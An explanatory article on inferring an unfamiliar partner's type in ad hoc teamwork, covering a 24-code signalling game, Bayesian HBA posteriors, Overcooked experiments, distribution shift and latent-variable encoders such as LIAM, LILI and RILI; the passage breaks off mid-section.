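# Inferring an unfamiliar partner's type during play, and why the inference fails on partners unlike those seen in training

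## What does it mean to infer a partner's type during play?

Ad hoc teamwork is the area of multi-agent research on how an agent can cooperate with teammates it has never met, with no chance to agree on anything beforehand. Rescue robots from different countries face this problem when they arrive at the same earthquake site, and so does a program that plays a cooking game with a person it knows nothing about. Such an agent can watch its partner's actions for evidence of how the partner approaches the task and, if it recognizes the approach early enough, adapt its own actions to fit. Researchers often call the agent they control the "ego agent" and the partner's way of playing its "type".

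### A game with 24 private codes

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a game small enough to work through by hand. Alice and Bob play 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters, A to D. Bob sees only the letter, and he can either guess the number or pass. A correct guess earns 1 point, a wrong guess loses 1, and passing scores 0. Alice can also call off a round, which scores 0. At the end of the round, Bob learns the true number.

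A pair that trains together settles on a code. One pair sends A for 1, B for 2, C for 3 and D for 4, while another swaps B and C. If every number gets its own letter, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such codes, all equally good. Each code is a convention, as is driving on the right. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough for them to coordinate once both know it.

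Suppose Bob now plays with a new Alice, whose code is picked at random from the 24. If he keeps decoding as he did with his old partner, he gets one letter in four right on average and loses half a point a round, or 8 points over the game. He would do better to pass every time, and far better still to learn the new code as he plays. If he passes on the letter B in round one and the number turns out to be 3, only 6 of the 24 codes remain possible. A second new letter leaves 2, and a third leaves 1. His chance of guessing these three letters correctly is 1 in 4, then 1 in 3, then 1 in 2, so guessing never gains him points on average. A careful Bob therefore passes on the first three new letters, gets everything else right, and finishes with 13 points (barring the very rare game in which only one or two numbers ever come up). Even this is three points fewer than the 16 he would have scored had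 he known the code from the start.

That calculation assumes that Alice never makes a mistake or changes her code, that Bob knows the code is one-to-one, and that the game automatically shows him the answer after every round. Much of the difficulty of the general problem comes from dropping one of these assumptions.

Partners also use incompatible conventions outside toy games. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had 32 language models solve mazes in pairs, with each agent given half the map. Nearly all the models did reliably worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. In one failed exchange, an agent gave coordinates as (row, column), while its partner, running on the same model, used (column, row).

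### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

The standard statement of the problem comes from *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010), which challenged the field to build an agent that works well with unknown teammates who can each contribute to the task. In its opening example, a cyclist falls in a foreign park and several strangers run to help, but none of them knows who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who speaks which language. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to three assumptions: the agent has had no prior coordination with its teammates, it cannot change how they work, and all of them share an objective, though a teammate may have other aims that do not conflict with it. Bob's position meets all three, because he cannot agree on a code with Alice in advance, he cannot reprogram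 her, and they win or lose points together.

Zero-shot coordination is closely related to ad hoc teamwork, and the literature does not separate the two consistently. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) consider agents that are designed separately and then paired once. In their example, two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent that trains with itself settles on one of the nine, and a separately trained agent will probably settle on a different one. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out. Neither player has to infer anything about the other, which Hu and colleagues give as one difference from ad hoc teamwork, where the agent typically learns about its teammates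 as they interact. They also assume that the partner's designers have prepared it for strangers too.

Later authors used the term more loosely. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) extends it to partners trained by other methods and to people, which brings it close to ad hoc teamwork. *CooT* (2025) reserves it for agents that do not adapt during play, while Ni and colleagues use it for agents that do. A reader can safely infer little from the label except that the agent had no extra training with its partner. The lever trick does not help in the signalling game, because all the letters are equally good and Bob has to learn Alice's code from Alice.

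### The partner as a hidden parameter

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a complete behaviour, a black-box program that takes in the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each action the partner could take next. The idea goes back to John Harsanyi's 1967 work on games of incomplete information. Because a type is complete, once Bob has settled on a code he can plan for letters he has not yet seen. A type can also be more complicated than a fixed code. For example, Alice might send the wrong letter one time in ten, or change her code whenever Bob guesses wrong twice in a row, and each of these behaviours is a type.

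The trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions recorded during play. Bob's trajectory consists of the letters, his guesses and the numbers that followed. The best response to a type is the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward when paired with that type. Bob's best response to a code is to read it backwards. The training population is the set of simulated partners with which the ego agent practises, and a held-out partner is one that the experimenters reserve for testing.

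*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) combines these pieces in one model, the hidden-parameter Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward and a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s. In the hidden-parameter version, the rule and the reward also depend on a quantity z that the ego agent never observes, so the rule becomes P(s′ | s, a, z). In this paper, z is the partner's strategy.

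The model puts a partner's strategy into the rules of the environment because, to Bob, Alice is part of the environment. Whether the guess "2" on the letter B earns or loses a point depends on her code, which he cannot see. If z is known and constant, the problem becomes an ordinary decision process, and solving it gives the best response to that partner. The full model also has a second rule for how z changes from one moment to the next. An earlier paper, *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020), held z constant within an interaction and let it change only between interactions, in response to what the ego agent had just done. Its air-hockey robot, for instance, faced an opponent that aimed each new shot away from the spot where the robot had last blocked. Letting z change during an episode is closer to how people behave, but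 it makes the inference harder.

### Inferring and responding

The agent has to estimate z from the trajectory and act well given that estimate. Stone and colleagues described a toolbox with one tool for each class of teammate, plus a method for identifying the teammate's class. Either part can fail without the other. Bob might identify the code and still play badly, or he might respond perfectly to the wrong code. The final score does not distinguish these cases.

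Many systems never make the split. Their designers train one policy with the whole population of partners to maximise its average return, which Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) write in *PopGen* as (1/K) Σ J(π, π_k), where J(π, π_k) is the expected return of policy π with the k-th of K partners. The policy is often a recurrent network, which has a memory of the episode so far. Its weights stay frozen during play, but its actions can still depend on what the partner has done, so the network can in principle infer the partner's type internally. The objective doesn't prevent this, and in the signalling game the Bob who learns the code earns the highest average return.

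Training may never get there, though. Take a population of just two Alices whose codes differ only in B and C. A Bob with no memory can guess 1 on A and 4 on D and pass on the rest, which earns 8 points on average with either partner. A Bob with a memory passes on the first B or C, learns from the answer which Alice he has, and takes 15. But the 8-point policy is much easier to find, and small steps away from it bring nothing. If Bob starts guessing on B, he gains with one Alice exactly what he loses with the other, until he has learned both to store an early answer and to use it later. With all 24 codes in the population, the best policy without memory is to pass every time and earn nothing. Ni and colleagues call the outcome a "static, generalist policy" and argue that it becomes harder to escape as the population grows. (Their own remedy is to train several specialists and choose among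 them during play.)

Some loss is unavoidable, however. Sriraman and colleagues point out that even a best response to a population can earn less with a given partner than a specialist would, because identifying the partner's type takes time. This is why Bob gets 13 rather than 16. A generalist that earns less than a specialist is therefore not necessarily playing a compromise strategy. A better sign of compromise is that it behaves the same way with every partner.

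### Overcooked

Most experiments on these questions use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a small grid and deliver as many soups as they can, typically within 400 time steps. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Each cook has six actions: four moves, standing still, and "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves depending on what is in front of the cook.

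The original five layouts pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks mostly have to avoid bumping into each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the pair does best by passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them round it, though this is not obvious. Conventions include who fetches onions and which way round the kitchen to walk, and the game doesn't reveal them at the end of a round. When the ego agent sees its partner heading towards the dishes, it has to decide whether the partner is about to serve the soup. If it guesses wrong, both cooks fetch a dish and the other pot stays half full.

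Overcooked also supplies some evidence against the more pessimistic view of single policies. Teiletche and colleagues had a language model write a population of partners with recognisably different habits, and trained one cooperator with all of them. Averaged over four held-out partners, the cooperator split its work almost evenly among four jobs: 26% was putting onions in pots, 26% starting the pots, 27% scooping soup and 21% serving. Cooperators from older methods concentrated on a few jobs; for one of them, onions made up 68% of its work and scooping 6%. The recorded games show the new cooperator changing roles with the partner, which the even average alone can't establish, since a cook who did a little of everything with every partner could produce the same average. It is unclear how much inference this takes, because a cook who always does the most pressing job will also end up in different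 roles with different partners. The result is also uncertain for the cooperator's worst partner, with whom it averaged 31.2 points against 11.2 for the best rival, but with a standard deviation of 44.6 across five training runs.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

An agent learns everything it knows about partners from its training population. Distribution shift is the difference between the training data and what the agent encounters in use, and with partners it can arise in three ways.

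The partner may use a strategy that Bob never saw in training. Suppose Bob trained with 20 of the 24 codes and now meets one of the other four. He will cope if he learned the general method of matching letters to revealed numbers, but not if he only learned to recognise those 20 codes. An Alice who sends A for both 1 and 2 is harder for him, because her code is not among the 24 at all.

Even when the partner's strategy is ordinary, the pair can end up in a situation new to the ego agent. Ni and colleagues note that agents that train together adapt to each other, which shapes their trajectories, so replacing one agent changes the trajectories. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) isolates this effect in another example with an Alice and a Bob. Here, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights a numbered bulb. Whether the number is odd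 or even always reveals the animal, so the pair needs no convention. Bobs trained with a single Alice still fail with unfamiliar partners because they have seen only the bulbs their own partner lights, while a Bob trained on random button presses scores perfectly with every partner.

They then tested how much of the trouble in Overcooked comes from this. They trained ten agents separately, each only with itself, and paired them up. Then they repeated the experiment, changing only the starting situations of the training episodes, which now came from games between different agents, while each agent still trained only with itself.

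| Layout | Standard training: with itself / with a stranger | Varied starting situations: with itself / with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

In Forced Coordination the gap nearly disappears. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit a good part of it remains, which could reflect clashing habits or situations that the sample missed. Agents also scored higher with copies of themselves in those two layouts, so some of the gain comes from better training in general. Still, the experiment is a reason to read Overcooked results carefully, because an agent that does badly with a stranger may have misjudged the stranger or may be in a situation it has never seen, such as one with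 a plate on a particular counter.

Finally, the partner may change during play. Suppose Alice swaps B and C after round 8. What Bob learned about those letters is no longer correct, and if he gives every round equal weight, the early evidence slows his adjustment to the swap. People and some artificial partners change their approach like this. Sriraman and colleagues study partners that can follow several conventions. With such a partner, the ego agent may do best to test which conventions the partner can follow and steer it towards a better one.

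Whether such a change counts as a shift depends on what the agent trained with and what it allows as a type. A type in Albrecht and colleagues' sense can include learning, so "Alice, who switches from this code to that one after round 8" is a valid type. But allowing a single switch at any point in the game adds 24 × 23 × 15 = 8,280 types to the original 24. In earlier experiments with people, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy instead kept only a few simple types and allowed for the possibility that a person moves between them.

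## How does an agent infer a type from likelihoods?

Crossing out codes, as Bob did to score 13 points, works only if Alice never sends the wrong letter, because a single mistake can permanently rule out her true code. Bob needs a method that weighs evidence. The standard one is Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2013) introduced in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*. The name refers to Harsanyi's games of incomplete information and Richard Bellman's equation for planning ahead.

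### The algorithm

The designer supplies a list of hypothesised types and a prior P(θ), which is the probability that the partner is of type θ before it has done anything. Each type gives a probability π(a | H, θ) for every action a that the partner might take after history H. As the partner acts, the agent works out how probable each type made the actions it saw. This is the likelihood, and in the standard version it is a product with one factor per action:

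L(H | θ) = π(a₁ | H₁, θ) × π(a₂ | H₂, θ) × … × π(aₜ | Hₜ, θ)

Here H₁ is the history just before the first action, H₂ the history just before the second, and so on. Bayes' rule turns the likelihood into a posterior, the probability of each type given what has happened:

Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ L(H | θ′) P(θ′)

The denominator adds up the same quantity over the whole list, so the posteriors sum to 1, even when the partner's real type is missing from the list. The agent then computes an expected payoff for each of its own actions x in the current state s:

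E(x | s, H) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H) Σ_a π(a | H, θ) Q(x, a | s, H)

Q(x, a | s, H) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, x, a) [u(s, x, a) + γ max_x′ E(x′ | s′, H′)]

T is the probability of the next state s′, u is the immediate payoff, γ is a discount between 0 and 1 on later payoffs, and H′ is the history extended by one step. For each action x, the agent weights everything the partner might do by the posterior and adds the immediate payoff to the best it can expect afterwards. It takes the action with the highest total.

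### Three rounds with an unreliable Alice

Suppose Alice follows one of the 24 codes but sometimes makes mistakes, sending the right letter with probability 0.9 and each of the three wrong letters with probability 1/30. Bob gives every code a prior of 1/24. In the first three rounds he sees A for 1, B for 2 and C for 3.

| Rounds that match the code | Number of codes | Likelihood for each code | Posterior of the whole group |
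|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.890 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.9² × 1/30 = 0.027 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 × (1/30)² = 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 11 | (1/30)³ ≈ 0.00004 | 0.0005 |

Only one of the 24 codes matches all three rounds, because D is then the only letter left for 4. Three codes match exactly two rounds, since any one of the three numbers can be the mismatch, and its letter must then swap with the letter for 4. Nine codes match exactly one round, because there are three choices for the matching number and, for each, three ways to arrange the other letters so that neither of the other two rounds matches. The remaining 11 codes match none. Each match multiplies a code's likelihood by 27 relative to a miss (0.9 divided by 1/30), so the code that matches all three rounds has a posterior of about 0.89, although the other 23 are still possible.

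Suppose that in round four the number is 1 again but Alice sends B. No code sends both A and B for 1, so if Bob assumed that Alice never made errors, every code would have a likelihood of zero and he could not compute a posterior. Because his model includes an error rate, the posterior of the leading code falls only from 0.89 to 0.83.

### When to guess

In most games an action affects what the agent learns and how the partner behaves later, so the formula includes future payoffs. Bob can ignore them here because his choice doesn't affect later rounds. Under the rules of Ni and colleagues, he sees the number at the end of the round whether or not he guessed, and an Alice with a fixed code doesn't respond to his guesses. He only has to compare payoffs within the round. If his best guess is right with probability p, guessing earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average and passing earns 0, so he should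 guess when p is above one half.

To find p, Bob first computes q, the sum of the posteriors of all the codes in which the letter he has just received stands for the number he has in mind. The letter alone gives no evidence about the code, because each letter turns up a quarter of the time under every code. Allowing for slips, p = 0.9q + (1 − q)/30, which exceeds one half when q is above 7/13, or about 0.54.

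Bob needs only one revealed answer to guess on a repeated letter. If B stood for 3 in round one and B comes again, q is 0.9 and p is 0.81, so Bob guesses 3. For a second new letter p is only 0.31, and for a third it is 0.44, so he passes on both, as he did with the flawless Alice. After the three rounds in the table, he should guess on every letter, because p is 0.86 for the letters he has seen and 0.81 for D, which he hasn't. Even if Bob knew the code for certain, he would be right only nine times in ten and average 0.8 points a round.

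Averaging over codes allows Bob to pass. If he decoded with only the likeliest code, he would never pass, since every code specifies a guess, and he would lose about a point over the first three new letters.

### Correct predictions about an unidentified partner

In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht and colleagues prove that the product posterior eventually gives correct predictions if the partner's type is fixed and on the list, and every type on the list has a nonzero prior. More exactly, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which the probability the agent assigns to any possible future course of play is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the true probability. The proof extends a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer from repeated games to games with changing states by treating the environment as another player whose actions are the state changes. Intuitively, a type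 that keeps predicting differently from the true type keeps losing probability relative to it, so the only other types left are those that make the same predictions.

The agent may never rule out those rival types. In an example from the same paper, the partner has two possible types and two actions, C and D. Both types play C if the agent has just played C. If the agent has just played D, they switch permanently to D with probability λ, which is 0.1 for one type and 0.5 for the other. An agent that always plays C predicts its partner perfectly but learns nothing about λ. If it plays D once and the partner switches immediately, the posterior of the λ = 0.5 type rises from 1/2 to 5/6 and stays there, because both types play D from then on.

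This does no harm as long as play continues as before, but the agent can't know what would happen if it acted differently. An Alice who changes her code whenever Bob guesses wrong twice in a row looks just like an Alice who never changes it, until he makes those two wrong guesses.

John Nachbar showed that requiring the true type to be on the list can lead to a contradiction when both players are learning and each responds perfectly to its beliefs in every conceivable history, because their best responses may lie outside the sets of strategies they consider possible. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, follows later work that requires accurate prediction and good responses only along the path that play actually takes, and excludes a class of adversarial games where even this fails. Kang models language-model agents as drawing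 one hypothesis at random from their posterior and responding to it, and proves that they eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

This guarantee is of limited use to a cooperating agent, because a pair can reach a poor equilibrium by settling on a worse convention that neither partner would gain by leaving on their own. The guarantee also applies to endless play, and Bob has only 16 rounds. If he drew a code at random in round one and acted on it, he would have a one-in-four chance of being right.

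### Partners that change

The theorem doesn't cover a partner whose type changes, and the product posterior can be undefined for such a partner. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner whose type is drawn at random each round from two deterministic types, one that always plays A and one that always plays B. Once the partner has played both actions, each type has a likelihood of zero because it gave zero probability to one of them, so the posterior is zero divided by zero.

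Giving each type an error rate prevents zero likelihoods, but the product of the likelihoods still responds slowly when a partner changes her behavior. If Alice swaps B and C after round 8, numbers 2 and 3 will have come up about four times in total by then, which puts her old code ahead of the new one by a factor of 27⁴. It then takes four contradicting rounds to bring the two codes level, and the second half of the game contains only about four.

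The remedy in both HBA papers is to add the probabilities instead of multiplying them:

L(H | θ) = π(a₁ | H₁, θ) + π(a₂ | H₂, θ) + … + π(aₜ | Hₜ, θ)

A single wrong prediction now removes only one term from a type's sum. For the partner who plays A or B at random, each type's sum is the number of rounds that type predicted correctly, and the posteriors settle at one half each, which is correct.

The sum posterior can stay uncertain about a partner whose type never changes. Suppose one type always plays A, another plays A or B with equal probability, and the partner is the first type. Each round adds 1 to the first type's sum and 0.5 to the second's, so the sum posterior stays at 2/3 and 1/3, although the true values are 1 and 0. The product posterior would put the first type above 0.999 after ten rounds. Albrecht and colleagues show that the sum posterior is guaranteed to find the true mixture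 only if, on average over time, the types stop overlapping (no two give any probability to the action that occurred) and stop behaving randomly. They advise designers to choose types that overlap little.

Bob can't follow that advice, because with 24 codes and four letters, any letter for a given number fits six codes. After the same three rounds that gave the right code a posterior of 0.89, the sum gives it 0.15. Bob's chance of being right is then below one half for every letter, so he always passes. More rounds don't change this, because the chance settles near 0.41 as each number comes up in a quarter of them. The ranking is still right, so Bob would decode correctly if he had to guess every time. But the probabilities themselves are wrong, which matters when he uses them to decide whether to pass.

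Albrecht and Ramamoorthy multiply each term of the sum by a weight that shrinks with age until old rounds no longer count. They tested this in a game where two players gathered food on a grid and the partner's type changed every 10 to 20 steps. The weighted sum did as well as HBA did when it was always told the current type. It did significantly better than the product, even when the product used only the nine most recent events.

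They also tested HBA on 427 visitors to a science exhibition, of whom 241 played rock-paper-scissors in matches of 20 rounds. With weights based on only the last six rounds, HBA had a winning rate of 53.7%, against 44.0% for an algorithm that counted how often the person had made each choice, though average payoffs did not differ significantly. They estimated that players changed type about every two and a half rounds, but this estimate comes from HBA's posteriors, and a posterior based on so few rounds will fluctuate even when the player's type stays the same.

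When there are several partners, their types may depend on each other, as when one always takes whichever role the other leaves. The posteriors above are computed separately for each partner, so they can't represent this dependence. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2014) proposes a posterior over combinations of types that can capture it, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of partners.

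### Does the prior matter?

If evidence outweighs the prior within a few rounds, the choice of prior should hardly matter. Suppose Bob is 90% sure that the new Alice uses his old partner's code and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 23, and her real code differs in B and C. His prior favours the old code over her real one by about 207 to 1. Two rounds that each reveal a 2 or a 3 multiply the odds in favour of her real code by 27² = 729, so Bob makes only about two wrong guesses because of his prior.

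The prior can have a more lasting effect, good or bad, when the partner reacts to what the agent does. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, tested HBA on all 78 structurally different games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. HBA considered ten possible types, always including the true one. It often found the true type in three to five rounds and usually in under 20, yet the prior still affected its payoffs significantly in matches of up to 10,000 rounds. According to the paper, different priors lead to different opening moves, the partner adapts to those moves, and the two then settle into different patterns of play.

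Looking further ahead sometimes reduced the effect, because an agent that looks far enough ahead will notice that it has started badly and change how it plays. It sometimes increased the effect, because two types may behave alike for the next few rounds and differ later. A short-sighted agent then opens the same way under either prior, while a more far-sighted one opens differently under each.

The study compared ten ways of computing a prior automatically. One of them, the utility prior, favours types that would be profitable partners. It takes the payoff the agent could earn with each type over the first five rounds, raises it to the tenth power and rescales, so a type worth 10% more gets about 2.6 times the prior. This consistently raised HBA's payoffs over a uniform prior, and a version based on the partner's payoffs raised the partner's. A prior that favoured a random half of the types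 had no consistent effect, so concentrating belief does not explain the gain. The utility prior seems to help, even though it has no bearing on who the partner is, because the agent starts by acting as if the partner were a good one. It earns more if that is true and soon finds out if it is not. In all these tests the true type was on the agent's list, which designers can't normally count on.

### Where the types come from

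The 24 codes follow from the rules of the game, but few tasks have rules that determine the possible types. For the exhibition, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy wrote the types by hand. Their list for rock-paper-scissors included a player who copies the opponent's last move and one who repeats a choice until it loses. In the study of priors, programs generated the types from each game's payoffs, for instance by evolving decision trees that earned high payoffs and differed from one another.

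A designer can also learn types from past data. *RecBayes* (2025) trains a recurrent network on recordings of earlier teams, and during play the network identifies which of those teams it is working with and which task they are doing. It needs only the agent's own partial observations, not the teammates' actions or the full state of the environment. The designer no longer has to write down π(a | H, θ), but the candidate types are still limited to known teams.

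*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the types. The model reads a record of someone's behaviour and writes many short Python programs that might explain it. Bayes' rule then weights the programs with the same error model as Bob's, in which the action a program predicts has probability 1 − ε and the other actions share ε equally. The method can also replace improbable programs with new ones, though this helped only when it started with few programs.

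The tests covered ten scripted behaviours in a grid world, such as patrolling or collecting blocks, and people who had been asked to act out the scripts. The method predicted people's next actions better than the three other methods tested and about as well as human observers did, although the observers were much better at predicting some routines, including a clockwise patrol. Because the people were following scripts, the result is weaker evidence about spontaneous behaviour. The study measured only prediction, and no agent had to use the predictions to cooperate.

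### The cost of planning

Updating the posterior takes little computation, with one multiplication per type for each observed action, much as in methods that weight competing experts. Most of the computation goes into the expected payoffs. Calculating them exactly requires a tree of every possible future, and Albrecht and colleagues note that the work grows exponentially with factors such as the number of players and actions. In practice, designers cut the tree off at a fixed depth or sample a few futures from it.

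Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, show that when partners follow fixed rules that depend only on the current state, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process in which the partners' types are the hidden part of the state. An exact solution gives the best action for every combination of visible state and posterior over types, which they found feasible to compute only for tiny problems. They compared 13 planners on route-planning problems ranging from two agents and about 70 states to 50 agents and some 10¹⁴⁵ states. A simple class of planners that they call safe agents did well enough in most cases, perhaps partly because a traveller can get far in this task by staying out of other people's way.

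A common shortcut is to plan as if the posterior will never change, act, update it and plan again. The original HBA formula did this, whereas the version given above recomputes the posterior along each imagined future. An agent that plans with a frozen posterior won't accept an expected loss now to gain information it could use later. In a version of the signalling game where Bob sees the number only if he guesses, such an agent passes in round one, because guessing loses half a point on average. He learns nothing, faces the same choice in round two, and ends the game with zero points. If Bob instead updates the posterior as he plans, he sees that what he learns from the first guess will make up for the expected loss when the letter comes up again.

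Another shortcut is to prepare a best response to each type, or group of types, in advance and use the posterior only to choose among them. Ni and colleagues tested such a method as a baseline in Overcooked. It was the only baseline that chose the same action as the partner's original teammate at least as often as their own method did, yet it scored lower on average. Matching the original teammate's actions more often evidently does not guarantee a better score, perhaps because a few moments in the game matter much more than the rest.

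The agent can also do this planning before the game starts. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that acting optimally on a posterior over partners is the same computation as solving a decision process whose state includes the agent's beliefs. Meta-reinforcement learning approximates that solution by training a network on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one. Some of these networks hold the posterior implicitly in their memory, while others learn an explicit approximation to it and use that to choose actions.

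## How does an encoder turn recent behaviour into a description of the partner?

A list of types works only if someone can write it out. Bob's 24 codes are no longer a complete list if Alices can also differ in how often they make mistakes, because an error rate can be any number between 0 and 1. Cooks in Overcooked vary in many more ways, such as how long they wait by a pot or how far they will walk around a partner, and these have no natural settings to list. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) note in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* that learning every partner's policy directly may take too much computation, but that policies often share enough structure for a few numbers to describe them. For example, a driver mostly needs to know whether the car behind will follow or overtake, not exactly how that car's driver steers.

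From about 2020, several groups therefore trained neural networks to produce these numbers from recorded behaviour. The network is called the encoder, and its output is the latent vector z.

### From a trajectory to an action

Suppose Bob practises with a large population of simulated Alices. The encoder takes a window of recent play as input. For Bob, each entry holds one round's letter, his own choice and the number the game revealed. In Overcooked, each entry would cover one time step and hold the cooks' positions, what they are carrying and what they just did.

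A recurrent network processes the window one entry at a time. At each step it updates a vector h with the same function, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the newest entry. The final h can therefore depend on everything in the window, including the order of events. Another layer turns h into a mean μ and a variance σ² for each component of z, which together describe a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, over possible values of z. The variance should be larger when the window fits a wider range of partners.

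During training, the decoder takes a z drawn from this distribution and the current observation. Bob's decoder would take z and the number Alice has just seen, and give a probability for each of the four letters. If z contains nothing about which letter Alice sends for 3, the decoder can't predict that letter, and the error changes the weights of both the encoder and decoder. The policy also takes z and the current observation, and reinforcement learning trains it to choose actions that earn reward.

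The decoder is often needed only during training. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) use it this way in LIAM, the system they present in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. LIAM's encoder takes only the ego agent's own observations and actions, while its decoder learns to reconstruct what the other agent observed and did. They discard the decoder after training, so the ego agent can then act without access to the other agent's view. In one of their tests, the agent gathers food on a grid and sees only four cells in each direction.

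### The training objective

An encoder and decoder of this kind form a variational autoencoder. In roughly the form that Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, give, training maximises

E_{z∼q(z|τ)} [ Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, oₜ) ] − β KL( q(z | τ) ‖ p(z) )

Here τ is the trajectory, q(z | τ) is the encoder's Gaussian, and p(aₜ | z, oₜ) is the decoder's probability for the partner's actual action aₜ after observation oₜ. The prior p(z) is usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and β is its weight.

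The first term rewards good predictions, and so pushes apart the vectors of partners who act differently. The KL term penalizes this separation. For each component of z it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is 0 if the encoder outputs the prior and about 3.8 if it outputs a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Moving away from the prior improves the objective only if the prediction term improves by more than this penalty.

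The signalling game shows the size of this trade-off for the Alice who sends the right letter nine times in ten. Without information about her code, the decoder gives every letter a probability of 1/4, for an average log-probability of −1.39 a round. If z identifies the code, the average rises to −0.43, a gain of about 15 over 16 rounds. Telling 24 equally likely codes apart adds at least ln 24, or about 3.2, to the KL term. With β at 1, the gain is larger than this penalty, so the encoder should learn the codes. With β at 10, the penalty is at least about 32, so the encoder scores better by giving every Alice the same z.

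If β is very small, the encoder can place the training partners at points far apart, each with almost no variance, and nothing in training determines how the decoder and policy handle vectors between those points. A moderate β makes neighbouring distributions overlap, so similar vectors have to lead to similar predictions. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows this effect in a task where simulated people differed mainly in the direction of a hidden target. The ideal map of these people is a ring, and of the β values tested, 0.1 came closest to producing one.

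When β is 1 and the decoder is fixed, raising the objective also brings the encoder's output, q(z | τ), closer to the true posterior over z given by Bayes' rule. This is because the log-probability of the data, which is fixed when the decoder is, equals the objective plus the KL divergence from q(z | τ) to that posterior (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018, *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*). The variable z takes the place of HBA's type θ, and the decoder takes the place of the formula that gives each type's action probabilities.

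### LILI and a strategy for each game

The air-hockey robot of Xie and colleagues used a simpler design with only part of the pipeline, called LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent). LILI is meant for an agent that meets the same partner or opponent many times. For example, it would suit Bob if he played repeated games with Alice and she picked a new code before each game based on how the last one went.

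LILI's encoder takes the states, actions and rewards of the last game and outputs z, which the policy uses throughout the next game. Afterwards, the decoder predicts each new state and reward in that game from z, the previous state and the ego agent's action. The encoder is a feed-forward network, and z is a single vector of eight numbers, with no variance and no KL penalty. In the first game z is all zeros, so LILI would not help Bob in a single game with a new Alice.

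The next game's z depends on what happens in this game, so the policy can learn to influence it. In one simulation, the agent chases an unseen target that moves along a circle. The target goes one way if the agent ends a game inside the circle and the other way if it ends outside. A version of LILI that maximised only the current game's reward learned to reach the target accurately. The full version learned to end some games inside the circle and others outside, which trapped the target near the agent's starting point.

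In air hockey, LILI blocked 91% of its last 100 shots against a scripted robot opponent, while the same learning algorithm without z blocked 44%. A version of LILI without deliberate influence also blocked 29 of 40 shots by one human expert, compared with 18 for the algorithm without z. Xie and colleagues had planned to test the full system with people, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, and people's less precise shots got past. The encoder may well have predicted where those shots would go, even though the robot then placed its paddle badly.

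### RILI and partners who follow different rules

LILI assumes that every partner changes strategy by the same rule. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) drops this assumption. In its main example, a robot pushes four coloured blocks across a table and a person stacks them. One person puts the nearest block at the bottom of the tower and another at the top, so the same push leads to different towers.

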